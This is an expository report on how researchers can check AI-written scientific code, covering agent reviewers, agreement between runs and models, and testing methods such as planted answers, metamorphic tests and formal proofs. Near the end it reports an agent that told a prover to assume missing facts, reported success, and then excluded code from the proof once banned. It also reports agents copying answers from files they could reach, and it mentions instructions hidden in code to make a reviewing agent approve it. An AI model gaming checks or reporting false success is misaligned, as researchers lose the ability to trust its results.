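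The scientists named reading the code as one of the agents' main strengths, in 28 of their 132 comments about what the agents did well. In one paper that claimed large gains in predicting which proteins interact, GPT-5.2 found that the code had used the test data to choose the final model. An expert confirmed this and added that the code stored the test result under the misleading name `best_valid_f1`, as if it came from separate validation data. This is a form of the leak that Samsonau describes.

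GPT-5.2 compared the equations in a paper on quantum wavefunctions with the code and showed that a reader could not tell which of two methods the authors had used. The expert who assessed this criticism was impressed, and admitted that they did not regularly check code because it would take "a substantial amount of time".

These comments show that agents can find serious problems in research code. They can't be used to measure recall, because nobody knows how many errors the code contained. The scientists who wrote them were rating whole reviews, not just the parts about code.

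The scientists rated 82% to 86% of the agents' criticisms as correct, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper. Their most common complaint was that agents didn't know what was normal in a field. One agent objected to ecological models that explained 5% to 36% of the variation in the data, and the expert replied, "I think the AI does not understand how hard ecology is!" In 37 comments, scientists reported that an agent had said something was missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 complained that a study of air pollution had not corrected a known bias, although the paper included an equation and several lines on the correction.

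AI reviewers can also miss errors when they lack specialist knowledge. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments with five Python functions, each with one planted bug. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much specialist knowledge the bug required. One function used the wrong method to interpolate a rate. In all five runs, the reviewer questioned whether the data were sorted, then declared the method correct. Five functions are too few to estimate a general detection rate, but the pattern matches the results for private code in CRBugBench, and research code contains many choices that take specialist knowledge to check.

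### The case for ending human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should replace mandatory human review for most software changes. The paper presents no new data. It argues, first, that agents can now do everything review is for, including finding defects, enforcing a common style and explaining the code to colleagues, and do it faster and more cheaply. Second, it argues that human review of agents' code gives false comfort. The code looks right and passes its tests, so reviewers approve it without really checking it, while the review queue keeps growing. Third, developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their working time on review, and what they catch is worth less as agents improve.

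*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research and found that the median amount of code from regular contributors rose by 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level on pull requests that used AI, and to 46% on the others.

Whether the person can go depends on how well that person reviews, which the example of the 500-line program from the previous section can illustrate. One line in 500 is wrong. Suppose that an agent finds 79.6% of the errors the person would catch and 64.2% of those the person would miss, as Opus 5 did in CRBugBench. The table gives the share of programs that would still contain an error after review:

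| Person's recall | Person alone | Agent alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 26% | 22% | 10% |
| 20% | 55% | 28% | 25% |

Removing a human reviewer who reads carefully more than doubles the share of faulty programs. A reviewer who only skims adds almost nothing, as Monperrus says. The agent's detection rates come from popular open-source software and would probably be lower for specialised research code, which strengthens the case for keeping a careful reader.

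The evidence for the claim about defects is weaker than the paper's tone suggests. In CRBugBench, the best agent's first five findings missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, and Opus 5.5 accepted nearly half of the wrong Django patches. Monperrus expects agents to miss some errors and proposes requiring several agents to agree, which helps less if the code's author and reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Monperrus also concedes that someone could hide instructions in code to make an agent approve it, a risk for anyone who has an agent review scripts from a stranger.

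The claim about explaining code to colleagues is also doubtful. Some programmers in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* fear that automated review, like rushed review, would erode reviewers' skills. A scientist also has reason to read the script because they will have to defend the analysis to colleagues, as Sutter did.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The CRBugBench researchers accept review by agents alone for small, low-stakes changes. Monperrus would keep human reviewers for high-risk changes and for code whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. Much research code depends on such requirements. For example, a filter that drops 184 eyes looks reasonable to any reviewer, human or AI, who hasn't been told which eyes the researcher meant to include.

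## Does agreement between runs or models show that code is right?

Researchers who doubt a generated result often run the request again or give it to a second model, and take matching answers as confirmation. This helps catch chance mistakes, because an LLM that swaps two variables in one run may well get them right in the next, and the results will then differ. It doesn't catch mistakes that every run tends to make, such as the strict inequality that dropped the same 184 eyes in six separate sessions.

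### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose that one checker misses a share *m*₁ of errors and a second checker misses a share *m*₂. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both checkers miss exactly the same errors. Then

P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + *r* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

The first term is the rate at which both checkers would miss an error if their misses were independent, and the second adds the misses they share beyond chance. If each checker misses 30% of errors, the share missed by both is 9% at *r* = 0, 19.5% at *r* = 0.5 and 30% at *r* = 1, where the second checker catches nothing that the first missed.

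The CRBugBench results give a rough estimate of *r* for a human reviewer and an agent. Claude Opus 5 missed 20.4% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 35.8% of those they had missed, which gives an *r* of about 0.17. That is low enough to make the agent a useful second reader, although the estimate depends partly on the benchmark's even split between the two kinds of bug.

Comparing two computed numbers has an advantage over comparing two verdicts, because two wrong programs may not give the same wrong number. Suppose two programs each have a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 4% of the time. If one in ten of those wrong pairs gives the same number, about 0.6% of matching results are wrong.

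Now suppose that *r* is 0.5 and that, when both programs are wrong, they give the same number three-quarters of the time. Both programs are then wrong 12% of the time, and a match lowers the researcher's risk of a wrong result only from 20% to 11%. These rates are invented, but they show how much the value of a match depends on *r*.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Engineers hoped to use agreement between programs long before LLMs existed. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method assumes that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

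Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the output with that of another program that had already been through several million tests.

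Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on each of two inputs.

Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs, so sharing a university does not explain the overlap. One program from Irvine failed on 97 inputs, and one from Virginia failed on only 323, including 94 of those 97. The correlation between their failures (*r*) is about 0.53.

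About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, some students tested whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. That angle is 180 degrees if the point lies between the other two and 0 degrees if it lies at one end, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson attributed this mistake to a poor grasp of geometry rather than to the specification.

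One of their possible explanations, which is especially relevant to generated code, is that compilers and tests catch most of the slips peculiar to one program but miss the misconceptions that many programmers share. If so, the errors in code that already runs well are more alike than those in a first draft, and comparing versions is least useful for finding the errors that remain.

Knight and Leveson tested only one problem, with programs of up to about 1,000 lines, and did not conclude that voting never works. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 23 models, five agent tools and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations tried, 48 produced a program that passed all 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

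Using a different programming language often made no difference. Ron and colleagues could compute *r* for 146 pairs of programs in different languages, and *r* was exactly 1 in 81 of them.

The most common shared fault was again geometrical. The specification requires a check of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle that contains them has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. Several agents could make this same mistake and agree on every result.

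Majority voting still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues simulated it for every possible group of three programs, the average fell from 387 to 131 failures per million inputs. Much of this drop came from outvoting a single very faulty program, which accounted for more than half of all the individual failures. Voting could not remove the shared fault, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

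### Voting among generated programs

Testing a single specification provides only limited evidence. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming-contest problems and 12 models, none among the largest. They kept only programs that passed three basic tests, much as a researcher might discard scripts that obviously don't work.

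A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability, the chance of passing every test, from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was only 24%. Rewording the request barely helped. Programs were more likely to fail together on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

No combination of models was more reliable than the best single model, so a researcher with access to a clearly stronger model may do better using it than polling several weaker ones.

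A vote can even make things worse. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, describe a "popularity trap", in which models converge on similar code that is wrong. Ten small open models each wrote ten possible fixes for each of 525 bugs in Java projects. The researchers then compared ways of choosing ten of the 100 candidates, and counted a bug as solved if at least one of the ten passed the project's tests:

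| Candidates chosen | Bugs solved |
|---|---|
| The ten most similar to the other candidates | 25 |
| One from each model | 97 |
| All ten from the best single model | 112 |
| Ten chosen to differ from one another | 164 |
| All 100 | 205 |

Popularity was a poor guide to correctness. However, this experiment measured similarity between the programs' text, so it provides little evidence about how well comparing their results would work. Ten near-copies are also little more informative than one attempt, which probably explains part of the low score.

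The success of varied candidates depended on tests that could identify a correct fix. On a set of contest problems, the same method did slightly worse than taking one program from each model.

Agreement is more likely to mislead when there are few possible wrong answers, as in a multiple-choice test. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select it.

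It is unclear whether better models will make agreement more informative. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of their errors on general benchmarks. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models.

### One model reviewing another's code

People often advise having one company's model review code written by another's. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. Each model wrote programs for 116 medium and hard contest problems, then reviewed its own programs and the other model's. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return either the original program or a corrected version.

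| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 26 | 5 | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 21 | 6 | 84.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 3 | 13 | 82.8% |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | 91.4% |

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 wrong programs, so a model can catch many of its own mistakes on a second reading. Opus fixed 26 of the same 33, but at least one of those fixes only removed formatting marks that had stopped the grader from reading the program. For these drafts, most of the benefit came from having any review at all.

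When GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus's programs, it broke more than four times as many as it fixed. In one case it replaced a working method with a new one that failed. GPT-5.5 was the weaker programmer on these problems, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using a different model as reviewer from the effect of using a weaker one. It also covers only one pair of models.

Xiang and colleagues suggest telling a reviewing model to decide whether a change is needed before writing one, so that it doesn't break correct programs. A researcher can also ask the model for a specific input on which the draft fails, then run the draft on that input.

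### Conventions that the code doesn't state

Contest problems state all their rules, but research code often depends on conventions that appear in neither the request nor the code. Zietsman (2026) studied this in three small experiments. Each used five faulty functions, and every reviewer read each function five times.

The first experiment used five textbook bugs, such as a leap-year function that mishandled century years, and Claude found all of them in every run. The second used bugs that broke a convention in a particular field, including the interpolation bug from the previous section, and Claude's results were mixed.

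The third experiment tested whether other models would find errors that had been missed. The reviewers were Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini, and Amazon Q, a coding assistant that runs on a version of Claude. One function checked the order of diagnosis codes in American hospital records. Under the coding rules, an external cause, such as a fall, can't be the principal diagnosis, but the function allowed it. None of the four models reported this error in any of the 20 runs.

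Another function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require, which are 30 minutes for jets and 45 minutes for piston aircraft. Gemini found the error every time, and the other three models never did. Claude gave the swapped figures as the official rule in all five runs. A majority vote among the four models would have approved this bug, although a second opinion from Gemini would have exposed it.

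In the second experiment, the functions' descriptions originally stated the conventions, so the reviewer could compare the code with its description. Zietsman had to remove these statements to make the test fair. This suggests a remedy, since a researcher who knows a convention can write it into the request.

Zietsman calls the results directional, because there were few runs and the bugs were planted rather than taken from real projects. Tests written in advance caught every bug, but their author knew where the bugs were. Two of the four reviewers in the last experiment were also Claude models. The experiments are good evidence that several models can miss the same convention, but not of how often this happens.

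### One request, many analyses

Runs can also disagree when a researcher expects them to match. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six models to analyse 12 years of government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The code had to combine the yearly files, identify reappointments, calculate each department's reappointment rate and fit a regression of that rate on the number of appointments. They made 480 attempts, ten for each combination of model, prompt style and temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are).

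The regression slopes differed in size and even in sign. Setting the temperature to zero did not ensure identical results, though many people expect it to make a model repeatable. Most runs matched the human analysis used for comparison in finding no significant relationship, but a few would have led to a different conclusion.

The models rarely differed in how they fitted the regression, but they did differ in how they prepared the data. Some left out files or read the years differently. Some sorted the records in another order, which changed which appointment counted as a person's first. They also handled records with no organisation differently, which changed the data used in the regression.

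Cui and Alexander propose that researchers have an LLM repeat an analysis in several independent runs, use models from at least two providers, and report the distribution of results instead of a single estimate. Their models could not revise a script after seeing its output. Agents can, so their results might vary less.

Agents that can run and revise their code still vary a lot in their conclusions. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) collected 4,946 analyses of three datasets by such agents. An AI auditor rejected a third of the analyses as invalid, but the rest reached opposite conclusions about the same hypotheses. Human analysts also disagreed about one of the datasets, which concerned whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. In an earlier study, 20 of 29 teams found significant evidence of bias.

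The wording of the request also affected the answer. Bertran and colleagues told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to search for an analysis that supported it. The second group supported the hypothesis more often, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible had a modest effect. A researcher who keeps asking for a better result can therefore produce several runs that agree because the prompts favored that result. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their prompts with their code and data, and to report how the result varies across reasonable analyses.

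A few choices can account for most of the variation in results. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude agents test six hypotheses on ten years of trading data for one investment fund. When the agents estimated the yearly change in trading volume, the middle half of their estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points. Some agents measured volume in dollars and others in shares, and this choice explained 95% of the variation. Among agents that used the same measure, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points. Both measures are defensible, so the researcher has to decide which one the question is about.

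Gao and Xiao then tried to bring the agents' estimates closer together. Written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the spread. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it sharply, but largely because the agents copied the methods in those reports. They agreed more without any new evidence about which method was right.

### Reading a match or a mismatch

When a question has one right answer, a mismatch between two results is stronger evidence than a match, because at least one result must be wrong. A researcher can find where the runs diverge by comparing intermediate results, such as the row count after each filter, much as Hatton compared seismic packages at 14 points. If the runs made different but reasonable choices, the mismatch shows how much the conclusion depends on those choices. The spread of results may understate the uncertainty, since Gao and Xiao's agents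 explored a narrower range of methods than human analysts had.

A match between runs is informative only if the runs are independent. In Gao and Xiao's trial runs, agents that could reach one another's files found and copied the answers. In Zietsman's third experiment, Gemini at first opened the files that described the correct behaviour, so Zietsman had to repeat Gemini's runs without access to those files. A second agent should therefore start in a fresh session with a clean copy of the data, and should not see the first agent's code or result.

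Even then, a match can't rule out a mistake that both runs share. Both may be based on the same misreading of an ambiguous request or on the same faulty source. Two runs could easily have relied on the paper that omitted a term from the tritium model, for example. More runs with the same mistake would make the researcher more confident without making the result more likely to be right. To find the mistake, the researcher needs information that didn't come from the models, such as the number of patients who should be in the analysis.

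## Which tests work when the right answer is unknown?

Researchers can test the code for a new analysis without knowing the result in advance, because they usually know something about how the code should behave. For example, they can say what it should do with data from six patients, or how the result should change if every score rises by the same amount.

One small fault is enough to compare these tests. Six patients score 68, 69, 70, 70, 71 and 72, and a study counts everyone who scores at least 70. The correct count is four, but this program returns two:

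```python
scores = [68, 69, 70, 70, 71, 72]
count = sum(score > 70 for score in scores)
```

It uses `>` where the rule needs `>=`, the same slip that dropped 184 eyes from the eye-disease analysis.

### Small cases worked out by hand

For this test, the researcher makes up a few records and works out the answer on paper. Four patients qualify but the program returns two, so the test exposes the fault in under a minute.

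The test would have missed the fault if the patients had scored 68, 69, 71 and 72. The correct and faulty programs would both have returned two, because nobody scored exactly 70. The most useful test cases are therefore the awkward ones, such as a score on the threshold, a missing age or a patient with two visits.

A test case can also be too simple to expose a fault. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had coding agents write security software and describes a fault in their code for one encryption method. The code packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the method, so it passed the published test cases for that version and failed those for the larger ones.

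Researchers can't work out a whole climate model by hand, but they can often check single functions within it. A hand count also depends on how the researcher reads the rule. Someone who misreads it as "above 70" will expect a count of two and approve the faulty code.

### Data with a planted answer

For a statistical analysis, the researcher can simulate data with a known effect and see whether the code finds it. Statisticians call this parameter recovery.

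Suppose patients qualify if they score at least 70. Scores in a simulated control group are whole numbers from 61 to 80, all equally likely, and a treatment adds 5 points to everyone's score. In the control group, 11 of the 20 possible scores are at least 70, so 55% of patients should qualify. In the treated group, 16 of the 20 are, so 80% should qualify. The planted effect is therefore 25 percentage points.

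The faulty program reports shares of about 50% and 75% in the two groups. Both are wrong, but the difference is still 25 points, so a researcher who checks only the effect will approve the code. Checking the share in each group exposes the fault if the simulation is large enough. With 10,000 patients per group, chance typically moves a share by about half a point, so a 5-point error is obvious. With 100 per group, chance typically moves it by 5 points, which could hide the error.

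The simulated data must also resemble the real data. If the simulation produces scores with many decimal places, almost nobody scores exactly 70 and the faulty program passes. *Generative AI-Based Monte Carlo Simulation for Method Evaluation Using Synthetic Multilevel Data* (2026) describes a way to choose realistic effects. The researchers fitted a model to real data on school students and used its coefficients as the true values when they simulated new outcomes.

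Simulating data with no effect is also useful. At the usual 5% significance level, a correct analysis should report a significant effect in about 5% of such datasets. A much higher share suggests an error in the code or the method.

*Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (Girshovitz, Zeltzer and Gilad-Bachrach, 2026) describes a system that writes causal analyses and tests them on simulated data with planted effects. For each study plan, the system simulated one dataset in which the plan's assumptions held and up to three in which they were broken. The generated script had to recover the planted effect and detect the broken assumptions. The agent that wrote the script could not see the true values.

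On 33 benchmark cases with precisely worded questions, the system's estimates had an average error of about 30%, compared with 39% for scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in one go. With vague questions, the scripts were more accurate. The system also failed to produce a confidence interval more often than the scripts did. With precise questions it failed in 11 cases, compared with 7 for the scripts, and with vague questions it failed in 13, compared with 5. Some of these failures were crashes. In others, the system had concluded that the data could not support a causal claim, which may have been correct.

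The system also reviewed its plans and audited its code, and some scripts never passed its checks, so the results don't show how well planted data works on its own. The system based the simulated data on its own plan, so a misunderstanding in the plan could affect both the data and the analysis. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing the planted effect and writing the simulation themselves.

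Planted answers also work for simulations that solve equations, where the technique is called the method of manufactured solutions. The researcher chooses a solution, works out which problem it solves, and gives the program that problem. For example, to test a program that solves *u*″ = *f* between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, the researcher could choose *u* = *x*³, whose second derivative is 6*x*, and enter *f* = 6*x* with end values of 0 and 1. A correct program returns 0.125 at the midpoint. A program with the wrong sign in front of *u*″ returns 2*x* − *x*³, which is 0.875 there.

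### Known limits and conservation laws

Theory often gives the answer in extreme cases. With a threshold of 0, all six patients should count, and with a threshold of 100, none should. The faulty program passes both tests. A threshold of 68, the lowest score in the data, is a better test. All six patients should still count, but the program returns five.

Under a conservation law, some total must stay the same, such as the energy in a closed system. Here, the patients above and below the cut-off must add up to six. If the script selects the lower group with `score < 70`, it finds two patients in each group, and the total of four shows that there is a fault. If it defines the lower group as everyone not already counted, the total is always six and the test can't detect the fault.

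In simulations, a popular check is to use finer and finer grids and see whether the answer settles down. Dovelos (2026), in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, tested how much this proves. The simulation calculated the electrical impedance of an electrode touching heart tissue, which is about 93.95 ohms. Dovelos took a correct program written by Claude Opus 5.5 and introduced five bugs, one at a time:

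| One-line bug | Answer in ohms |
|---|---|
| One outer boundary insulated instead of grounded | 94.16 |
| Conductivities of tissue and blood swapped | 136.7 |
| Voltage applied to only one face of the electrode | 390.9 |
| Factor of 2π missing from the current | 590.0 |
| Distance from the axis missing from the equation | 0.393 |

All five faulty programs converged on an answer as the grid got finer. So did a program written by the smaller model Qwen 3.8, even though the program never solved the equation. Convergence shows that a program is consistent with itself, but it may still be solving the wrong problem.

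Checking whether the answer is roughly the right size would have caught the bug in Qwen's program, which was wrong by a factor of more than a million. But it would have missed four of the five bugs, because they produced answers within a factor of ten of the truth.

Dovelos caught all five bugs with a separate checker that compares a solution with a written description of the physics and calculates guaranteed bounds on the answer. The checker rejected the insulated boundary because the solution did not have the required voltage there, even though the answer was only 0.2% off. The checker covers only a narrow class of equations, and five bugs are too few to estimate a detection rate.

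Another check puts the computed solution back into the equation to see how well it fits. If the equation is L(*u*) = *f*, the relative residual is

‖L(*u*) − *f*‖ / ‖*f*‖

and should be close to zero. *AutoNumerics* (2026) uses this check on generated programs when no exact solution is available. However, each program calculates its own residual, so a program with the wrong equation could report a small one. It is safer to calculate the residual in a separate script.

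### Metamorphic tests

In a metamorphic test, the researcher changes the input and states how the output must change, without needing to know the right output for either the original or the changed input.

Adding 5 to every score and to the threshold should leave the patient count unchanged. The correct program returns four both times, but the faulty one also passes this test because it returns two both times.

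Another relation does expose the fault. Since all the scores are whole numbers, lowering the threshold from 70 to 69.5 should change nothing. The correct program still returns four, but the faulty one goes from two to four. However, a researcher who thinks of this test probably already suspects a problem at the boundary.

In *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted faults in 12 small scientific programs to measure how much the choice of metamorphic relation matters. They scored sets of relations by roughly the share of faults they exposed. Relations aimed at the type of fault scored 0.275 on average, compared with 0.061 for the others. The difference was smaller than the large effect the researchers had targeted, and even the well-aimed relations missed most faults.

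Metamorphic tests can work better in a field with well-developed theory. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, tested models for finding the best plan within certain limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. A larger budget should never make the best plan worse, and if there is no demand to meet, the cost should be zero. They derived a set of such relations and proved that a model that uses every quantity correctly will pass them all.

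The tests raised no false alarms on 326 correct models and caught 56.1% of the main types of planted error. They also caught 40.4% of the errors that left the model's answer unchanged, which a comparison of the answer with a known result would miss.

Checking whether a result moves in the right direction misses some errors. If one cost is in cents instead of dollars, for example, changing that cost still moves the result as expected. Swapping all the figures for two interchangeable products may reveal the error, because the best total should stay the same.

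The guarantee against false alarms also depends on correctly labelling each number as a budget, a cost and so on. In tests on generated models, an LLM did the labelling. Among models that had given the right answer, only 23.2% of the warnings pointed to a real defect in the model's structure.

Physical relations need similar care. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) recommends stating when each relation applies and how much deviation to tolerate. For example, rotating the input to a fluid simulation should rotate the output, but only if the walls and forces rotate too. LLMs can suggest relations, but an expert should confirm them, as *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

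### Random inputs and stated properties

Property-based testing checks a general statement about the output on many random inputs. The researcher supplies the statement and a description of valid inputs. This example uses Hypothesis, a Python library that generates the inputs, to test a function that returns the qualifying scores:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers(0, 100)))
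def test_selection(scores):
    selected = select_qualifying(scores)
    assert all(score >= 70 for score in selected)
```

The faulty program passes because everyone it selects does score at least 70. The property doesn't cover the people the program leaves out. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of a test that checks whether a sorted list is in order but would pass a program that loses some of the numbers.

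A test that requires every excluded patient to score below 70 would expose the fault, provided that the inputs include a score of exactly 70. That score will almost certainly appear among a thousand random whole numbers from 0 to 100, but almost certainly not among a thousand random decimals. When a test fails, the testing library Hypothesis looks for a simpler input that also fails, which here could be a single patient with a score of 70.

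LLMs can write useful tests of this kind. The agent in *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) looks in Python code and its documentation for properties the code should have, then tests them. In its original trial, described by Naziri and colleagues, the agent tested 933 modules from 100 Python packages, including NumPy and the data-analysis library pandas, and reported 984 likely bugs. The agent's developers reviewed 50 of the reports that an LLM had ranked highest and judged that 28 described real bugs.

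Naziri and colleagues then used the agent on ten major programs, including the machine-learning library PyTorch and the database PostgreSQL. They filed 180 bug reports, of which 44 duplicated other people's. Of the other 136, the programs' maintainers had confirmed 65 and rejected 3, and the rest were awaiting a response. Most of the bugs produced wrong results, which a test that looks only for crashes would miss.

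These programs have detailed documentation, which stated the property being checked in 78% of the tests. A laboratory script seldom has such documentation, so the researcher would have to supply the properties.

### Comparison with a reference implementation

A researcher who has a trusted program for the same task can run it and the new script on the same data. If an old spreadsheet counts four patients and the new script counts two, the researcher knows without counting by hand that at least one is wrong.

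An independent reference can catch errors that a program's own tests miss. In Philipp's project, an agent wrote software for SSH, a standard for secure connections, and swapped two inputs when calculating the encryption keys. The software connected to OpenSSH, a widely used SSH program, but the first encrypted message failed. Two copies of the agent's software would probably have decrypted each other's messages, since both would have made the same swap.

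A reference implementation can be wrong too, or share a mistake with the new program. *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks* (2026) therefore tested its reference program with a manufactured solution. In one version of the test, the errors grew slightly as the grid got finer, when they should have shrunk. This can mean that the program is faulty or that the test problem is unsuitable, and the researcher has to find out which before relying on the reference.

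A new method has no reference implementation, but it may have a special case that an older program can handle. For example, a new model for patients grouped by hospital should give almost the same answer as an ordinary regression when the hospitals do not differ.

### Scanning for known mistakes

A tool can look for some common mistakes without running the code or knowing its purpose. Samsonau's scicode-lint, released in March 2026, scans Python code for 66 of them, including data leakage and random seeds that have no effect. For each one, a small LLM reads the file and answers a specific question that larger Claude models wrote in advance, such as whether the code calculates a mean from data that include the test set. The small model can run on a laboratory's own computer, so the code need not be sent to an outside service.

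Samsonau reports the tool's precision, which is the share of its warnings that are correct, and its recall where the number of bugs was known:

| Code scanned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 50 generated scripts with 148 planted bugs | 58% | 85% |
| Public notebooks, leakage during preprocessing | 65% | 100% |
| Public notebooks, repeated use of the test set | 80% | 18% |
| Code from 38 papers, used to improve the questions | 62% | Unknown |
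| Code from 35 other papers | 54% | Unknown |

The results from the public notebooks are the most reliable because people had labelled the leaks in them. For the published papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each warning was correct. The tool scored 97.7% on its own short test files, but Samsonau had used those files to develop the questions.

Precision was lowest for the most serious problems. In the 38 papers, only 5 of the 21 warnings that scicode-lint rated critical were correct. The tool also missed every case in the notebooks where training and test data overlapped. A warning is a reason to check the line, but a clean scan is weak evidence that the code has no leakage.

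The tool would be very unlikely to find the fault in the patient count, because `score > 70` is correct for a study that counts scores above 70, and the tool cannot determine which rule the researcher meant.

### Proof by computer

A test covers only the inputs someone tries. In a formal proof, a program called a prover establishes that code meets a specification for every input the specification allows. The researcher or an agent has to write that specification in precise logical language.

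If the specification requires the number of scores of 70 or more, the faulty program cannot pass. If it requires the number above 70, the prover will accept the faulty program and reject the correct one. If it requires only a count between zero and the number of patients, the prover will accept both.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. In one, the plotting library Matplotlib cut off part of a histogram because it had miscalculated the box around the data. The specification requires every point to lie inside the box and every side to touch a point. Without the second requirement, a program could draw an enormous box and still pass.

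About a quarter of the fixes by Claude Opus 4.8 that passed all the ordinary tests were still flawed. Giving the agent a correct formal specification raised its success rate from 85.0% to 95.1%. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, and those that failed usually covered only part of the required behaviour.

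The 95.1% result shows how much a good specification can help, but most researchers could not easily write one as good, because Ma and colleagues had the correct fix and its tests when they built theirs.

*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports a better result for generated specifications, which matched the problem description in 97.4% of cases on a set of benchmark problems. The benchmark's own specifications had faults in 16 of 188 cases. Requirements are usually clearer in benchmark problems than in bug reports, which probably explains much of the difference from the 56%.

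Showing a model faulty code may also lead it to write an incorrect specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models by giving them a requirement together with an incorrect program. A correct specification should make the proof fail. GPT-5.5's specifications made it fail more often than those of the other models, but only about a third of the GPT-5.5 specifications that did so were faithful to the requirement.

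Philipp's software passed 49,280 proof checks, including every check on the SSH code with the swapped inputs. The specification did not cover the order of those inputs. For all the communication protocols, the proofs ruled out run-time errors, such as reading outside an array, but did not show that the code met the standard.

Agents can also weaken a proof. When one of Philipp's agents could not complete some checks, it told the prover to assume the missing facts and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded parts of the code from the proof instead. Anyone who relies on a proof should read its assumptions and exclusions as well as the specification.

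Proofs are starting to take less human time. Philipp spent about six hours supervising an agent on a proof for one encryption method, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that the main task may soon be deciding what to prove. A prover cannot help with that because, as *Intent Formalization* (2026) points out, only the user can say whether a specification is right.

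### Tests written by the model

Coding agents often write tests along with the code. If a model treats "at least 70" as "more than 70", it may write a faulty program and a test whose expected result also leaves out patients at exactly 70. The test then passes despite the error and gives the researcher false confidence.

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured how often tests trigger a fault without detecting it. They collected 6,066 faulty programs written by five LLMs, leaving out faults that were easy to catch, and had an LLM write tests for them. The tests triggered about a third of the faults but detected only 1% to 2%, mainly because their expected results were wrong. Similarly, the six patients' scores make the faulty code miscount, but a test that expects a count of two will still pass.

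A smaller experiment in *Nexus* (2025) points to the same weakness. On most benchmarks, about 80% to 91% of the incorrect tests written by GPT-4.1-nano had errors in the expected output, and the rest had errors in the input.

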